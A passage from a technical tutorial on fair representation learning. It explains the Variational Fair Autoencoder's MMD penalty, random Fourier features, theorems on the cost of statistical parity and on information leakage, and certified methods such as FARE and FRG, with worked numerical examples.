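where the averages run over the codes that the encoder draws. The first term is reconstruction. The second compares the person's code with the codes that the model expects for someone with that label, so it pulls people with the same label towards the same region. The third is the charge for information in $z_2$.

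If a person's label is missing, the model infers it. The bound for that person, $\mathcal{L}_u$, averages over the possible labels, weighted by their probabilities under $q(y \mid z_1)$, and includes a penalty when those probabilities differ from $p(y)$. A lender could use this for applicants it refused, since it has their records but will never know whether they would have repaid. The inferred labels would come from a classifier trained only on accepted applicants, so they may be wrong for refused ones. Louizos and colleagues used this feature in a test on product reviews, treating the labels for one product category as missing.

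In these bounds the logistic regression learns only from people without labels, which is the wrong way round for a classifier. Kingma and colleagues corrected this by adding an ordinary classification loss with a weight $\alpha$, and Louizos and colleagues did the same. The objective for both layers is then

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{VAE}} = \sum_{\text{labelled}} \mathcal{L}_s + \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \mathcal{L}_u + \alpha \sum_{\text{labelled}} \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid z_1)\big].$$

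The VFAE paper has a minus sign in front of the last logarithm. Training maximises this objective, so the minus sign would reward wrong predictions. It was probably copied from the formula by Kingma and colleagues, where it is correct because they minimise that formula.

### Why the prior does not make the codes independent

In both versions of the story, s and the code are independent by assumption. It is tempting to conclude that the encoder's codes are independent of s too, but the assumption concerns imaginary people whom the model generates. The codes that a vendor sees come from the encoder and from real records. Their distribution in group s is

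$$q(z_1 \mid s) = \text{the average of } q(z_1 \mid x, s) \text{ over the real people in group } s.$$

In the one-layer model, this average would equal the prior in every group if the decoder reproduced each group's distribution of records exactly and the encoder's estimates were exact. The real codes would then also be independent of the sensitive attribute. Neither condition is realistic for a small network and a limited set of records.

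A deeper problem with the two-layer model is that it treats y as independent of s, and so assumes that the groups have equal base rates. Suppose that 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, and that training has gathered the codes of high earners in one region, as the second term of $\mathcal{L}_s$ encourages. Then 30% of men's codes and 10% of women's lie in that region. If the groups are equal in size, anyone who finds a code there can guess "man" and be right 75% of the time. Louizos and colleagues give the correlation between S and Y as a particular reason for leaks, and *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018), which extends their model, gives the same reason. To reduce leaks, Louizos and colleagues add a penalty that compares the two groups' actual codes.

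### Maximum mean discrepancy

The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines the MMD as the largest difference between the two groups' averages of $f(z)$ for any function $f$ in a class of smooth functions. Finding that function is like training a probe, except that the probe must be smooth and the largest difference can be computed with a formula.

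The formula uses a kernel, a function $k(z, z')$ that measures how similar two codes are. Louizos and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(z, z') = e^{-\gamma \lVert z - z' \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls, and so how wide the kernel is. With $N_0$ people in one group and $N_1$ in the other, the penalty is the squared MMD:

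$$\ell_{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N_0^2}\sum_{n,m} k(z_n, z_m) + \frac{1}{N_1^2}\sum_{n,m} k(z'_n, z'_m) - \frac{2}{N_0 N_1}\sum_{n,m} k(z_n, z'_m).$$

In words, it is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. If the groups have the same codes in the same proportions, people are on average as similar to the other group as to their own, so the total is zero.

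In a small example, each code is a single number and $\gamma = 1$. Two men have the codes −1 and +1, and two women both have the code 0. Both groups have the same mean, so a penalty that compared only the means would be zero. Calculating the squared MMD takes three steps.

- Within the men there are four pairs, counting each man with himself. Two pairs have similarity 1 and two have similarity $e^{-4}$, or 0.018, so the average is 0.509.
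- Within the women every pair has similarity 1, so the average is 1.
- Between the groups every pair is at distance 1 and has similarity $e^{-1}$, or 0.368.

The total is 0.509 + 1 − 2 × 0.368, or about 0.77. The largest possible value with this kernel is 2.

A different kernel could miss the difference. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features of the code, and the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two groups' average features. With the linear kernel $zz'$, the only feature is the code itself, so the MMD compares means. A second-order polynomial kernel, such as $(1 + zz')^2$, adds the square of the code, so the MMD also compares variances, as *A Deterministic Sampling Method via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Flow with Adaptive Kernel* (2021) explains. The Gaussian kernel has an infinite list of features covering every power of the code, which *Moment Matching Deep Contrastive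 Latent Variable Models* (2022) derives from a Taylor expansion.

| Codes in the two groups | Linear kernel | Second-order kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| {−1, +1} and {0, 0} | 0 | 1 | 0.77 |
| {−1, +1} and {−1.41, 0, 0, +1.41} | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The groups in the second row have the same mean and variance, and only the Gaussian kernel separates them. Gretton and colleagues prove that, for codes that stay within a bounded region, the MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero if and only if the two distributions are identical. An MMD of exactly zero would therefore make the representation invariant. LFR's parity term lacks this guarantee, since $L_z$ is zero for the leaking LFR codes even though their MMD with the same kernel is 0.35.

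### Random Fourier features

The formula for the penalty compares every person with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the number of people. Louizos and colleagues avoid the comparison with a technique from Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. It replaces the infinite list of features with a short random one. Each feature multiplies the components of the code by random numbers, adds the results to a random shift, and takes the cosine:

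$$\psi_j(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos\!\big(\sqrt{2\gamma}\; w_j \cdot z + b_j\big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, D,$$

where the entries of $w_j$ are standard normal and $b_j$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. For any two codes, multiplying their features pairwise and adding up gives the Gaussian kernel on average. The penalty is then simply the squared distance between the two groups' average feature lists.

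A single cosine is enough for the worked example. The average of $\cos(1.5z)$ is 0.07 over the men's codes (−1 and +1) and 1 over the women's codes.

Louizos and colleagues use 500 features. Rahimi and Recht prove that the chance of an error of a given size in a kernel value falls exponentially as the number of features grows. With 500 features, the typical error is at most about 0.045, for kernel values between 0 and 1.

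The features make the amount of computation proportional to the number of people, which greatly reduces it for large batches. It is doubtful that they reduce it for the batches of 100 that Louizos and colleagues used. An exact penalty needs at most 10,000 kernel values per batch, while 500 features for each of 100 people come to 50,000 numbers, and each number takes about as much arithmetic as a kernel value. Modern hardware computes either almost instantly at this size.

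The scale inside the cosine in the VFAE paper, $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$, also doesn't match the paper's stated kernel, so anyone who reimplements the method should check it. That scale corresponds to the kernel $e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/\gamma}$, which equals the stated one only when $\gamma = 1$. A programmer who used the printed scale and set $\gamma$ to 0.01 to get a wide kernel would get a very narrow one. The paper reports no value for $\gamma$, so readers can't tell which width produced its results.

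### The full objective

Subtracting the penalty from the earlier objective gives the complete VFAE:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{VFAE}} = \mathcal{F}_{\text{VAE}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{MMD}}\big(Z_{1,\,s=0},\; Z_{1,\,s=1}\big).$$

The weight $\beta$ does the same job as LFR's $A_z$. Raising it makes the codes more similar across values of S but worsens reconstruction and prediction. When S and Y are correlated, raising $\alpha$ works against this similarity, because a code that predicts Y better also tends to reveal more about S. For this reason, Louizos and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1 on the three datasets about people. They set it to 200 on photographs of faces, where the lighting is unrelated to the person's identity.

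*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* chooses $\beta$ on validation data and multiplies the penalty by the batch size. The bound is a sum over everyone in the batch, so it grows with batch size, while the squared MMD does not. Without this scaling, a larger batch would weaken the penalty relative to the bound. The networks are small, with a single hidden layer of 100 units in each part of the model for the Adult data.

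With more than two groups, the penalty compares each group's codes with everybody's and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{k} \ell_{\text{MMD}}\big(Z_{1,\,s=k},\; Z_1\big).$$

Louizos and colleagues give this formula in a footnote, and their experiment with faces has five groups, one for each lighting direction. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) argues that the MMD approach does not extend readily to attributes that are continuous or have more than two values. The formula resolves this objection for a handful of groups but not for a continuous attribute. Age in years, for example, would first have to be divided into bands, and the penalty would ignore any differences within a band.

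Small groups are hard to protect even when the attribute is discrete. A group that makes up 1% of the population averages one member per batch of 100 and is missing from 37% of batches. A penalty computed from one or two people is mostly noise, so protection is likely to be weakest for the smallest minorities unless the batches are larger or include more of their members.

### Encoding a new person

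VFAE's encoder takes S as an input, so the trusted party must know the sensitive attribute of every new applicant, as with LFR. Later researchers have treated this as a drawback. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) penalises mutual information instead, and its method needs the attribute only during training.

The encoder receives S so that it can remove group differences while keeping other information. Suppose a test score averages 60 among men and 50 among women, with the same spread. An encoder that receives S can subtract each group's average and keep the rest of the score intact. Without S, the encoder can match the groups only by making the score less precise or dropping it, unless other columns reveal the group. But when the encoder subtracts group averages, a man and a woman who both score 55 get different codes, −5 for him and +5 for her. LFR can also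 give different codes to people with the same features, because it uses separate feature weights for each group.

For a new person, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The trusted party could pass on the mean as the best single summary, but Louizos and colleagues instead draw a random code, $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, and predict from that. They report that the extra noise helps with invariance.

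Sampling the code at random can make the sensitive attribute harder to recover. Suppose the code is one number, normally distributed with a mean of +0.5 for every man and −0.5 for every woman. A probe that sees the means can identify sex correctly every time. If the standard deviation is 1 and the probe sees only one random draw per person, it is right at most 69% of the time when the groups are the same size.

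The protection depends on releasing only one random draw of each applicant's code. A vendor who could submit the same applicant 16 times and average the codes would identify the sensitive attribute correctly 98% of the time, and a vendor who received the means wouldn't need to average. The MMD penalty compares the distributions of random draws, so a small MMD during training implies little about the means. In LFR, the same difference exists between the drawn prototype and the vector of probabilities, but VFAE uses the safer option, the random draw. Random codes also leave some decisions to chance, as LFR's drawn prototypes do.

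### What the penalty does not guarantee

Gretton and colleagues' theorem concerns an MMD of exactly zero between two full distributions. Training a VFAE makes the MMD between two samples small, using one kernel width, and the other terms of the objective limit how small it gets.

The sample is small because the penalty is computed on one batch at a time. Gretton and colleagues show that the estimate approaches the true MMD at a rate proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, and that no test can be sure of detecting a difference from a fixed number of people. To adapt their example, suppose men's codes follow a continuous distribution, and each woman's code is picked at random from a fixed list of 2,500 codes drawn from that distribution. Someone with the list can identify almost every woman. But about 61% of samples of 50 women contain no repeated code, and such a sample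 looks exactly like 50 codes from men. An encoder is unlikely to produce this arrangement by itself, but the example shows that detection can't be guaranteed in general.

The estimate is also biased upwards because it counts each person's similarity to themselves. For two groups of 50 with identical distributions, the penalty averages 0.04 × (1 − the typical similarity between two people). Training over many batches averages out the noise but not this bias. The only way to reduce the bias is to make everyone's codes more alike, which does not improve fairness.

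Kernel width matters more. If the kernel is too narrow, the similarity between any two different people is close to zero. In 50 dimensions, two independent standard normal codes have a squared distance of about 100, so with $\gamma = 1$ their similarity is around $e^{-100}$. The penalty for two groups of 50 is then 0.04 whether or not their distributions match, and its gradient is too small to help the encoder improve.

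If the kernel is too wide, it treats all pairs of codes as almost equally similar. In the worked example, widening the kernel by lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.01 reduces the squared MMD from 0.77 to 0.0003, though the codes still separate men from women perfectly. Deka and Sutherland (2022), in *MMD-B-Fair*, warn that an encoder can hide information at a scale very different from that of a single kernel. Their method therefore uses a grid of Gaussian kernels of different widths.

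The two-layer VFAE can lower the penalty especially easily without removing information about S, by shrinking its codes $z_1$. Dividing all the codes by ten has the same effect on the penalty as lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.01. The rest of the objective can stay the same, because the decoder and the classifier can multiply their weights by ten and the distribution $p(z_1 \mid z_2, y)$ can shrink with the codes. With $\gamma$ fixed, the objective therefore rewards smaller codes even if they contain as much information about S as before. A random forest could still predict S from them just as well, because rescaling doesn't affect it. In a one-layer model, the fixed prior would discourage shrinking, because codes with too little noise increase the loss. How much the codes shrink in training is an empirical question, and depends on the starting weights and on when training stops. Resetting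 $\gamma$ for each batch, based on the typical distance between its codes, would remove the incentive to shrink them.

Even when the MMD is accurate, a small nonzero value does not guarantee that decisions will differ little between the groups. For any function in the kernel's class, the gap between the groups' average values is at most the MMD times a number that grows with the function's steepness. This limits the gap for a vendor who uses a gently varying score, but the bound does not apply to a vendor who uses a cut-off, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 lies outside the class.

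Finally, the penalty has a finite weight, $\beta$, so training will leave a difference between the groups wherever removing it would increase the reconstruction or prediction loss by more than it would reduce the weighted penalty. When base rates differ, the penalty always conflicts with the other terms. A very large $\beta$ would favor invariance, but might make reconstruction and prediction much worse. When Deka and Sutherland trained a simpler network on the Adult data with a classification loss and a directly minimised, normalised MMD, the penalty dominated the classification loss. The representations were perfectly fair, but predictions of income from them were no better than chance.

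## What theorems say about removal and its cost

Deka and Sutherland's perfectly fair but useless representations are an extreme case, but some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when an encoder enforces parity between groups with different base rates. One theorem gives the minimum loss. Others concern whether an encoder can remove the sensitive attribute at all, and what a trusted party can promise about classifiers it has never seen. LFR and VFAE only partly meet these theorems' assumptions.

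### The price of parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier satisfies statistical parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the gap between their base rates:

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1|,$$

where $\text{Err}_s$ is the share of group s that the classifier gets wrong and $p_s$ is the group's base rate.

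The proof is short. Parity means that the classifier approves the same share, r, of both groups. If a share p of a group has a positive true label, a classifier that approves r of them must get at least $|p - r|$ of the group wrong, however well it ranks people. The triangle inequality then gives

$$|p_0 - p_1| \;\le\; |p_0 - r| + |r - p_1| \;\le\; \text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1.$$

Suppose 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, roughly as in the Adult data, and two thirds of the people are men. The table shows the errors of a classifier that ranks everyone perfectly within each group but must approve equal shares of men and women.

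| Share approved in each group | Men wrong | Women wrong | Sum | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 19% | 0% | 19% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 10% | 9% | 19% | 9.7% |
| 30% | 0% | 19% | 19% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 10% | 29% | 39% | 16.3% |

The two groups' error rates always add up to at least 19%, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.5% or more. Overall error is lowest when all the mistakes fall on the smaller group. A vendor who looks only at overall accuracy would therefore choose the classifier in the third row, and might not notice that it is wrong about almost one woman in five.

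The theorem applies to every classifier that satisfies parity, with or without a representation, so no improvement to LFR or VFAE can bring the error below this minimum. A vendor can lower the minimum only by accepting some disparity. The sum of the error rates is then at least the gap in base rates minus the discrimination score. With a score of 0.05, the minimum in the example falls from 0.19 to 0.14.

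Zhao and Gordon tested the result on Adult, where the base rates were 0.310 and 0.113, a gap of 0.197. They trained a neural network to predict income, then trained it again with an adversary trained to recover gender from the network's last hidden layer.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Discrimination score | Minimum sum under the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
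| none | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The results are consistent with the theorem but hardly test it, because even without an adversary the errors add up to 0.275, more than the 0.197 that exact parity requires. Income is hard to predict from these columns, and the bound doesn't account for that difficulty. A weight of 5 removed most of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely reduced discrimination further. The theorem can't explain that last loss, which probably comes from the training method.

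More encouragingly, Zhao and Gordon also prove that the gap between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' representations, and the difference between the best decision rules for the two groups. Making the representations alike shrinks the distance between them. They report that the error gap gradually decreased in their experiment, but it fell only from 0.115 to 0.106 and then rose to 0.112.

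### Effectiveness and harmlessness

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask when removal could cost nothing. They call a fair representation effective if it contains no information about S in a case where ordinary training would have kept some. They call it harmless if it contains as much information about Y as the original features do:

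$$I(S; Z_{\text{ordinary}}) > I(S; Z_{\text{fair}}) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y; Z_{\text{fair}}) = I(Y; X).$$

Jones and colleagues argue that no representation can be both effective on the training data and harmless on the test data if both datasets come from the same distribution.

The proof divides a person's features into task features, which the condition of interest causes, and attribute features, which the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion is a task feature and the colour of the surrounding skin is an attribute feature.

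- Ordinary training keeps attribute features only if they improve the prediction of Y. Removal can therefore be effective only if they do so in the training data.
- A fair representation depends on task features alone. It can therefore be harmless only if attribute features add nothing in the test data.
- If the training and test data have the same distribution, these two requirements contradict each other.

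The first step assumes a well-trained model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on too little data may pick up useless information about S, and that removing this information might improve accuracy.

The second step fails for some encoders that use the sensitive attribute. In the earlier example of a test on which men average 60 and women 50, suppose people succeed at a job if they score above their own group's average. The encoder that subtracts group averages uses the gender column, but its output is independent of gender and predicts success perfectly. If ordinary training would have kept both the score and the gender column, this encoding is both effective and harmless on a single distribution. LFR's separate feature weights and VFAE's use of S in the encoder are meant for cases like this.

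The conclusion still holds when base rates differ. Suppose an invariant code kept all the information that a full record, including S, contains about Y. Each person's chance of a positive label would then be the same given the code as given the record. A group's base rate is the average of these chances over its members. Since the codes have the same distribution in every group, the base rates would have to be equal.

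Removal can help when the training data contain a misleading association that will be absent when the model is used. Jones and colleagues tested this on five sets of medical images, with 11 combinations of dataset and attribute and 660 training runs. They altered half of the positive cases in one group by blurring the images, deleting the cases or labelling them as healthy. They trained an ordinary network and an adversarial network on the altered data and tested both on unaltered images. The adversarial network did better for the disadvantaged group mainly when the images were blurred and the group was easy to recognise from an image. It brought little benefit when cases were missing or wrongly labelled. When the group was hard to recognise, adversarial training made accuracy substantially worse for both groups.

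On unaltered data, removal left accuracy about the same or reduced it. Jones and colleagues see this as support for their theorem. But they treat the unaltered data as unbiased, and the theorem doesn't require any loss of accuracy on unbiased data, so the training method may again be responsible for the reductions. None of these tests used LFR or VFAE.

Removal also need not reduce accuracy if the attribute is irrelevant to the task, like the lighting in Louizos and colleagues' photographs of faces. In the Adult data, gender is related to income, so we should expect removing it to reduce accuracy.

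### Mutual information behind the two penalties

LFR's parity term and VFAE's MMD penalty both stand in for the mutual information $I(Z;S)$, which is hard to compute directly. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, state the underlying problem as

$$\text{maximise } I(X; Z \mid S) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Z; S) < \epsilon.$$

The representation should contain as much information as possible about a person beyond the sensitive attribute, while revealing less than a chosen amount, $\epsilon$, about the attribute. Instead of this limit, LFR and VFAE use a penalty with a fixed weight, which is $A_z/A_x$ for LFR and $\beta$ for VFAE.

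The comparison is only approximate, as Song and colleagues say. They note that all the penalties lead to independence at their optimum. This holds for VFAE's MMD with a Gaussian kernel, but for LFR only if the vendor receives a drawn prototype. If the groups are equal in size, a drawn prototype reveals at most $L_z/2$ bits about the group even away from the optimum, by an inequality of Lin's that Zhao and Gordon use in their own proofs. A small MMD has no comparable guarantee.

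VFAE has a second penalty that limits the leak, the divergence term of the variational autoencoder. For any fixed prior $p(z)$, Song and colleagues show that

$$I(Z; S) \;\le\; I(Z; X, S) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x, s)\,\|\,p(z))\big].$$

A code can't contain more information about S than it contains in total, and the divergence term puts an upper bound on that total. The bound is valid but usually far too loose to be useful. In one of Song and colleagues' runs on Adult, the divergence was 9.95, while they estimated the actual leak at 0.08. Gender contains less than 1 in the same units, so a bound of 9.95 would hold even if the code revealed gender completely.

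The bound also applies only to the one-layer VFAE. The two-layer version compares the encoder's codes with $p(z_1 \mid z_2, y)$ instead of a fixed prior, so when base rates differ between groups, a code can reveal information about S through the label without being penalized.

*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* derives a sharper bound, which also explains why it helps to give the decoder the sensitive attribute. For an encoder that sees only X,

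$$I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) - I(Z;X \mid S) \;\le\; I(Z;X) + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x \mid z, s)\big] - H(X \mid S).$$

The first term is the total information in the code. The second is the reconstruction error of a decoder that already has S. The third is the uncertainty about a record once S is known, which depends only on the data and so stays fixed during training. If the code is compact and the decoder still reconstructs well, the code's limited capacity must be taken up by information other than S.

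VFAE's encoder also receives S, but the same steps work if one replaces $I(Z;X)$ with $I(Z;X,S)$. The divergence term is an upper bound on this quantity, so the first two terms add up to at most the loss that a one-layer VFAE minimises before the MMD penalty. The leak is no larger than the amount by which that loss exceeds $H(X \mid S)$, the lowest loss any model could reach. A one-layer VFAE that reached this minimum would have no leak and no need for the MMD penalty. But nobody knows $H(X \mid S)$ for real records, and the loss of a small network that models a hundred columns could easily exceed it by more than one bit, the most information a yes-or-no attribute can contain.

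The same paper calls the MMD penalty "somewhat ad hoc" and describes its own penalty, the average of $\mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z))$, as having equivalent minima. This is too strong, because the KL penalty, taken alone, is zero only if everyone has the same distribution of codes, which makes the code useless, while the MMD is zero whenever the groups have the same distribution of codes, even if individuals within each group have very different codes.

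An adversary instead gives a lower bound on the mutual information between Z and S. Mutual information equals $H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$, and the average log loss of any classifier that predicts S from Z is at least $H(S \mid Z)$. Subtracting that loss from $H(S)$ therefore gives a minimum for how much Z reveals about S. A successful probe proves that Z leaks information, but the leak can still be large when a probe fails. For the same reason, an encoder trained against a weak adversary may still leak S.

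Song and colleagues object on practical grounds that a fixed weight does not correspond to any particular limit on the leak. A user who wants $I(Z;S)$ below 0.1 has to train with one weight, measure the result and try again. Their method raises the weight automatically during training whenever the representation exceeds the limit. In a test with several fairness limits on Adult, finding suitable fixed weights by repeated doubling took 12 times as much computation as their method. They left VFAE out of a test with 18 groups because they considered it restricted to two, though the formula in Louizos and colleagues' footnote covers more.

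### Can a deterministic network remove anything?

Bounds on mutual information are of little use if training cannot reduce it. Cerrato and colleagues present a theorem to this effect for networks without randomness. Each layer computes $\sigma(Az + b)$, where A is a matrix of weights and the activation $\sigma$ is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The functions tanh and sigmoid have this property. The theorem states that

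$$I(Z; S) = I(X; S) \quad\text{at every layer.}$$

The reasoning is that each layer is one-to-one, so someone with unlimited skill could recover the original record from the code and learn exactly as much about S as the record reveals. Cerrato and colleagues say this holds even when the code has fewer numbers than the record.

A layer with an injective activation can still merge two records, because the weight matrix is applied before the activation. For example, a layer that adds two columns turns both (1, 3) and (2, 2) into 4, and no activation can separate them again. If the first column is gender and the second is independent of it, the weights (0, 1) remove gender completely. Even a matrix that keeps the number of columns the same can merge records. The theorem therefore also needs the condition that the weights keep all the records in the data distinct.

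For a finite dataset, this condition is easier to meet than the examples suggest. Two different records get the same code only if the weights cancel their difference exactly, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of doing so. Even a layer with a single output would almost certainly give every distinct record its own number. Training does not choose weights at random and may push them towards values that cancel S, but it usually will not reach those values exactly. If the features vary continuously, however, reducing the number of dimensions normally destroys information.

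Mutual information is an awkward measure for deterministic codes because it ignores how close the codes are to each other. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and an encoder gives every man the code 0.5001 and every woman 0.4999. The code contains one bit of information about gender, as much as if the values were 1 and 0. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that such codes may be harder for a real classifier to separate, and that computers round numbers. They also point out that when the data are discrete, $I(Z;S)$ changes only in jumps, which makes it difficult to minimise by gradient methods.

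When random noise is added to the codes, they leak less information about group membership the closer together the groups' codes are. In the earlier example with means of +0.5 and −0.5, standard normal noise reduces the information in one draw from 1 bit to about 0.16 bits, and moving the means closer together reduces it further. Coarse rounding merges many nearby codes. If the encoder rounds every code to the nearest whole number, 0.3001 and 0.2999 both become 0, although 0.5001 and 0.4999 still end up apart. With only a few possible codes, many people share each one, and the leak depends on the mix of groups at each code. ReLU, a common activation that turns every negative number into zero, also falls outside the theorem because it merges inputs.

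The theorem doesn't apply to VFAE because VFAE passes on a random draw, but a vendor who received the means instead would have a deterministic code. LFR's vector of probabilities is deterministic, though it doesn't have quite the form that the theorem assumes. Expanding LFR's squared distances gives $x_i^2$ terms that are the same for every prototype, so they cancel in the softmax. Within a group, the vector is therefore a softmax of K weighted sums of a person's columns, and with typical prototypes it gives different records different codes. The groups' separate feature weights can also give different codes to a man and a woman whose other columns are identical. The theorem doesn't apply to a drawn prototype, both because the draw is random and because the resulting code is coarse.

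Cerrato and colleagues' large experiment fits this pattern, because automated probes recovered S more readily from deterministic codes, including LFR's, than from VFAE's. The experiment can't confirm the theorem's exact equality, since a probe gives only a lower bound on how much information about S a code leaks.

### Guarantees for every downstream classifier

A trusted party needs a promise about decisions, and McNamara and colleagues show how to get one from a limit on what anyone can learn about S. Take any rule that turns codes into approvals, and read each approval as a guess that the person belongs to group 1. The balanced error rate of that guess is

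$$\text{BER} = \tfrac12 P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 0) + \tfrac12 P(\hat Y = 0 \mid S = 1) = \tfrac12\,(1 - \text{difference in approval rates}).$$

A rule that discriminates strongly is therefore a good probe for S. If every probe has a balanced error rate of at least $\text{BER}^*$, no vendor's decision rule can have a discrimination score above $1 - 2\,\text{BER}^*$. For example, if the best probe has a balanced accuracy of 60%, no rule can score above 0.20. The bound is tight because a malicious vendor can reach it by using the best probe as its decision rule.

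Zhao and Gordon also use the quantity $1 - 2\,\text{BER}^*$, which is the total variation distance between the groups' codes. They prove that the groups' error rates add up to at least the gap in base rates minus this distance. Reducing the distance therefore tightens the limit on discrimination but raises the minimum total of the error rates. If an encoder keeps the distance to 0.05, every vendor's discrimination score is at most 0.05, and with base rates of 0.30 and 0.11, every vendor's error rates for the two groups add up to at least 0.14.

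McNamara and colleagues give a second, less useful version based on entropy. When the groups are equal in size, a leak of 0.1 bits allows a discrimination score of up to 0.37, and a leak of 0.01 bits allows up to 0.12. When the groups are unequal, the bound stays high even if there is no leak. With Adult's proportions of about 67% men and 33% women, the bound is 0.51 for a code that reveals nothing about gender, although the true maximum is zero.

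They also show that a small difference in approval rates doesn't guarantee a reasonable ratio between them. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. In the earlier example, one in a thousand members of one group and no members of the other belong to a certain prototype. A vendor who approves only that prototype has a discrimination score of 0.001 and a ratio of zero. A guarantee for the ratio has to limit how much any code reveals about group membership, however rare the code is.

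Separating the trusted party from the vendor can itself make decisions worse. McNamara and colleagues define the cost of mistrust as the extra loss, counting both accuracy and fairness, from making the best decisions on the encoded data instead of the original data. It is zero if everyone who shares a code would have received the same best decision from the original data. Otherwise, they bound it using the average reconstruction error, provided that the probabilities of Y and S change gradually with a person's features.

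All these guarantees assume that the best possible probe is known. McNamara and colleagues estimated it with a one-hidden-layer neural network in their experiments on Adult and on criminal-justice records from Florida. The theorem holds for any classifier, but the estimate used in it may be too optimistic if a stronger probe exists or the sample is small.

### Certified methods

Later methods try to turn these bounds into certificates that hold for people outside the training data. One of them, FARE, restricts the encoder to a finite set of codes. An auditor can then determine the best probe by counting how many members of each group have each code, and needs to allow only for sampling error. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that FARE kept discrimination low but that its certified bounds were often several times larger than the desired limit (*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable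 High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*).

Their own framework, FRG, lets the user choose a limit $\epsilon$ on the discrimination score and a permitted probability of failure $\delta$. It aims to ensure that

$$P\big(\text{the discrimination score is at most } \epsilon \text{ for every downstream classifier}\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

FRG sets aside part of the data and trains an encoder on the rest. It then trains an adversary to predict S from the codes and applies the adversary to the people it set aside. It uses the results to compute a confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. If the whole interval lies within $\epsilon$ of zero, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't test another encoder on the same people, because with enough attempts an unfair one would eventually pass by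 chance.

Whether an encoder passes can depend on the size of the held-out sample. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.08 and $\delta$ is 0.1, and the adversary predicts "man" for 52% of men and 48% of women. With 1,000 people from each group, the interval extends to about 0.077 and the encoder passes. With 500 from each, it extends to about 0.092 and the encoder fails, though the observed difference is still 0.04.

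Luo and colleagues state three assumptions: the samples are independent and identically distributed, there are enough of them for a t-test, and the adversary is the best possible one. The third assumption is the weakest. The held-out test protects against chance, but if a vendor has a better probe than FRG's adversary, the real discrimination score can exceed the certified limit. FRG's limits are tighter than FARE's partly because they depend on this assumption. A change in the population after the encoder's release would also invalidate the certificate.

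Luo and colleagues trained each method 20 times on Adult, Heritage Health and a newer income dataset, with $\delta$ set to 0.1. FRG stayed within its limits in at least 90% of runs and returned a solution in at least 90%. Several earlier methods met the limits on validation data but often broke them on test data. Twenty runs are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, since a method that fails 20% of the time would fail at most twice in about one in five such experiments.

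As published, LFR and VFAE neither let the user set a limit in advance nor include a held-out test that could stop the release of a leaky encoder. Their penalties measure differences only in the training data. Neither method provides a useful bound on what an arbitrary vendor could do with the released representations.

LFR and VFAE could gain some of these guarantees without changing how they encode people. If LFR released only sampled prototypes, it would have a finite set of codes, like FARE, and every vendor's discrimination score would be at most $L_z/2$. An auditor could estimate this bound from held-out people. FRG's unsupervised encoder already uses the objective of a one-layer VFAE, with the fairness limit in place of the MMD penalty, so FRG's test would also work for VFAE's random codes. The certificate would still depend on the strength of the adversary.

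## What the two original papers measured

LFR and VFAE came without certificates, so the case for each depended on the experiments in its paper. Both papers report accuracy, discrimination scores and probe results, though the LFR probe (2013) was much weaker than the VFAE probes (2015).

### The 2013 comparison

Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with three classifiers on the Adult, German credit and Heritage Health data. Plain logistic regression, which ignores fairness, was the baseline. Fair naive Bayes, a method by Kamiran and Calders, ranks the training examples by their estimated probability of a positive label. It then relabels the highest-ranked negative members of the protected group as positive until both groups have the same share of positives, and trains on the altered labels. Regularised logistic regression, by Kamishima and colleagues, adds a penalty based on the mutual information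 between the sensitive attribute and the predictions. None of these methods produces a representation that other models could use, so the comparison could only cover decisions.

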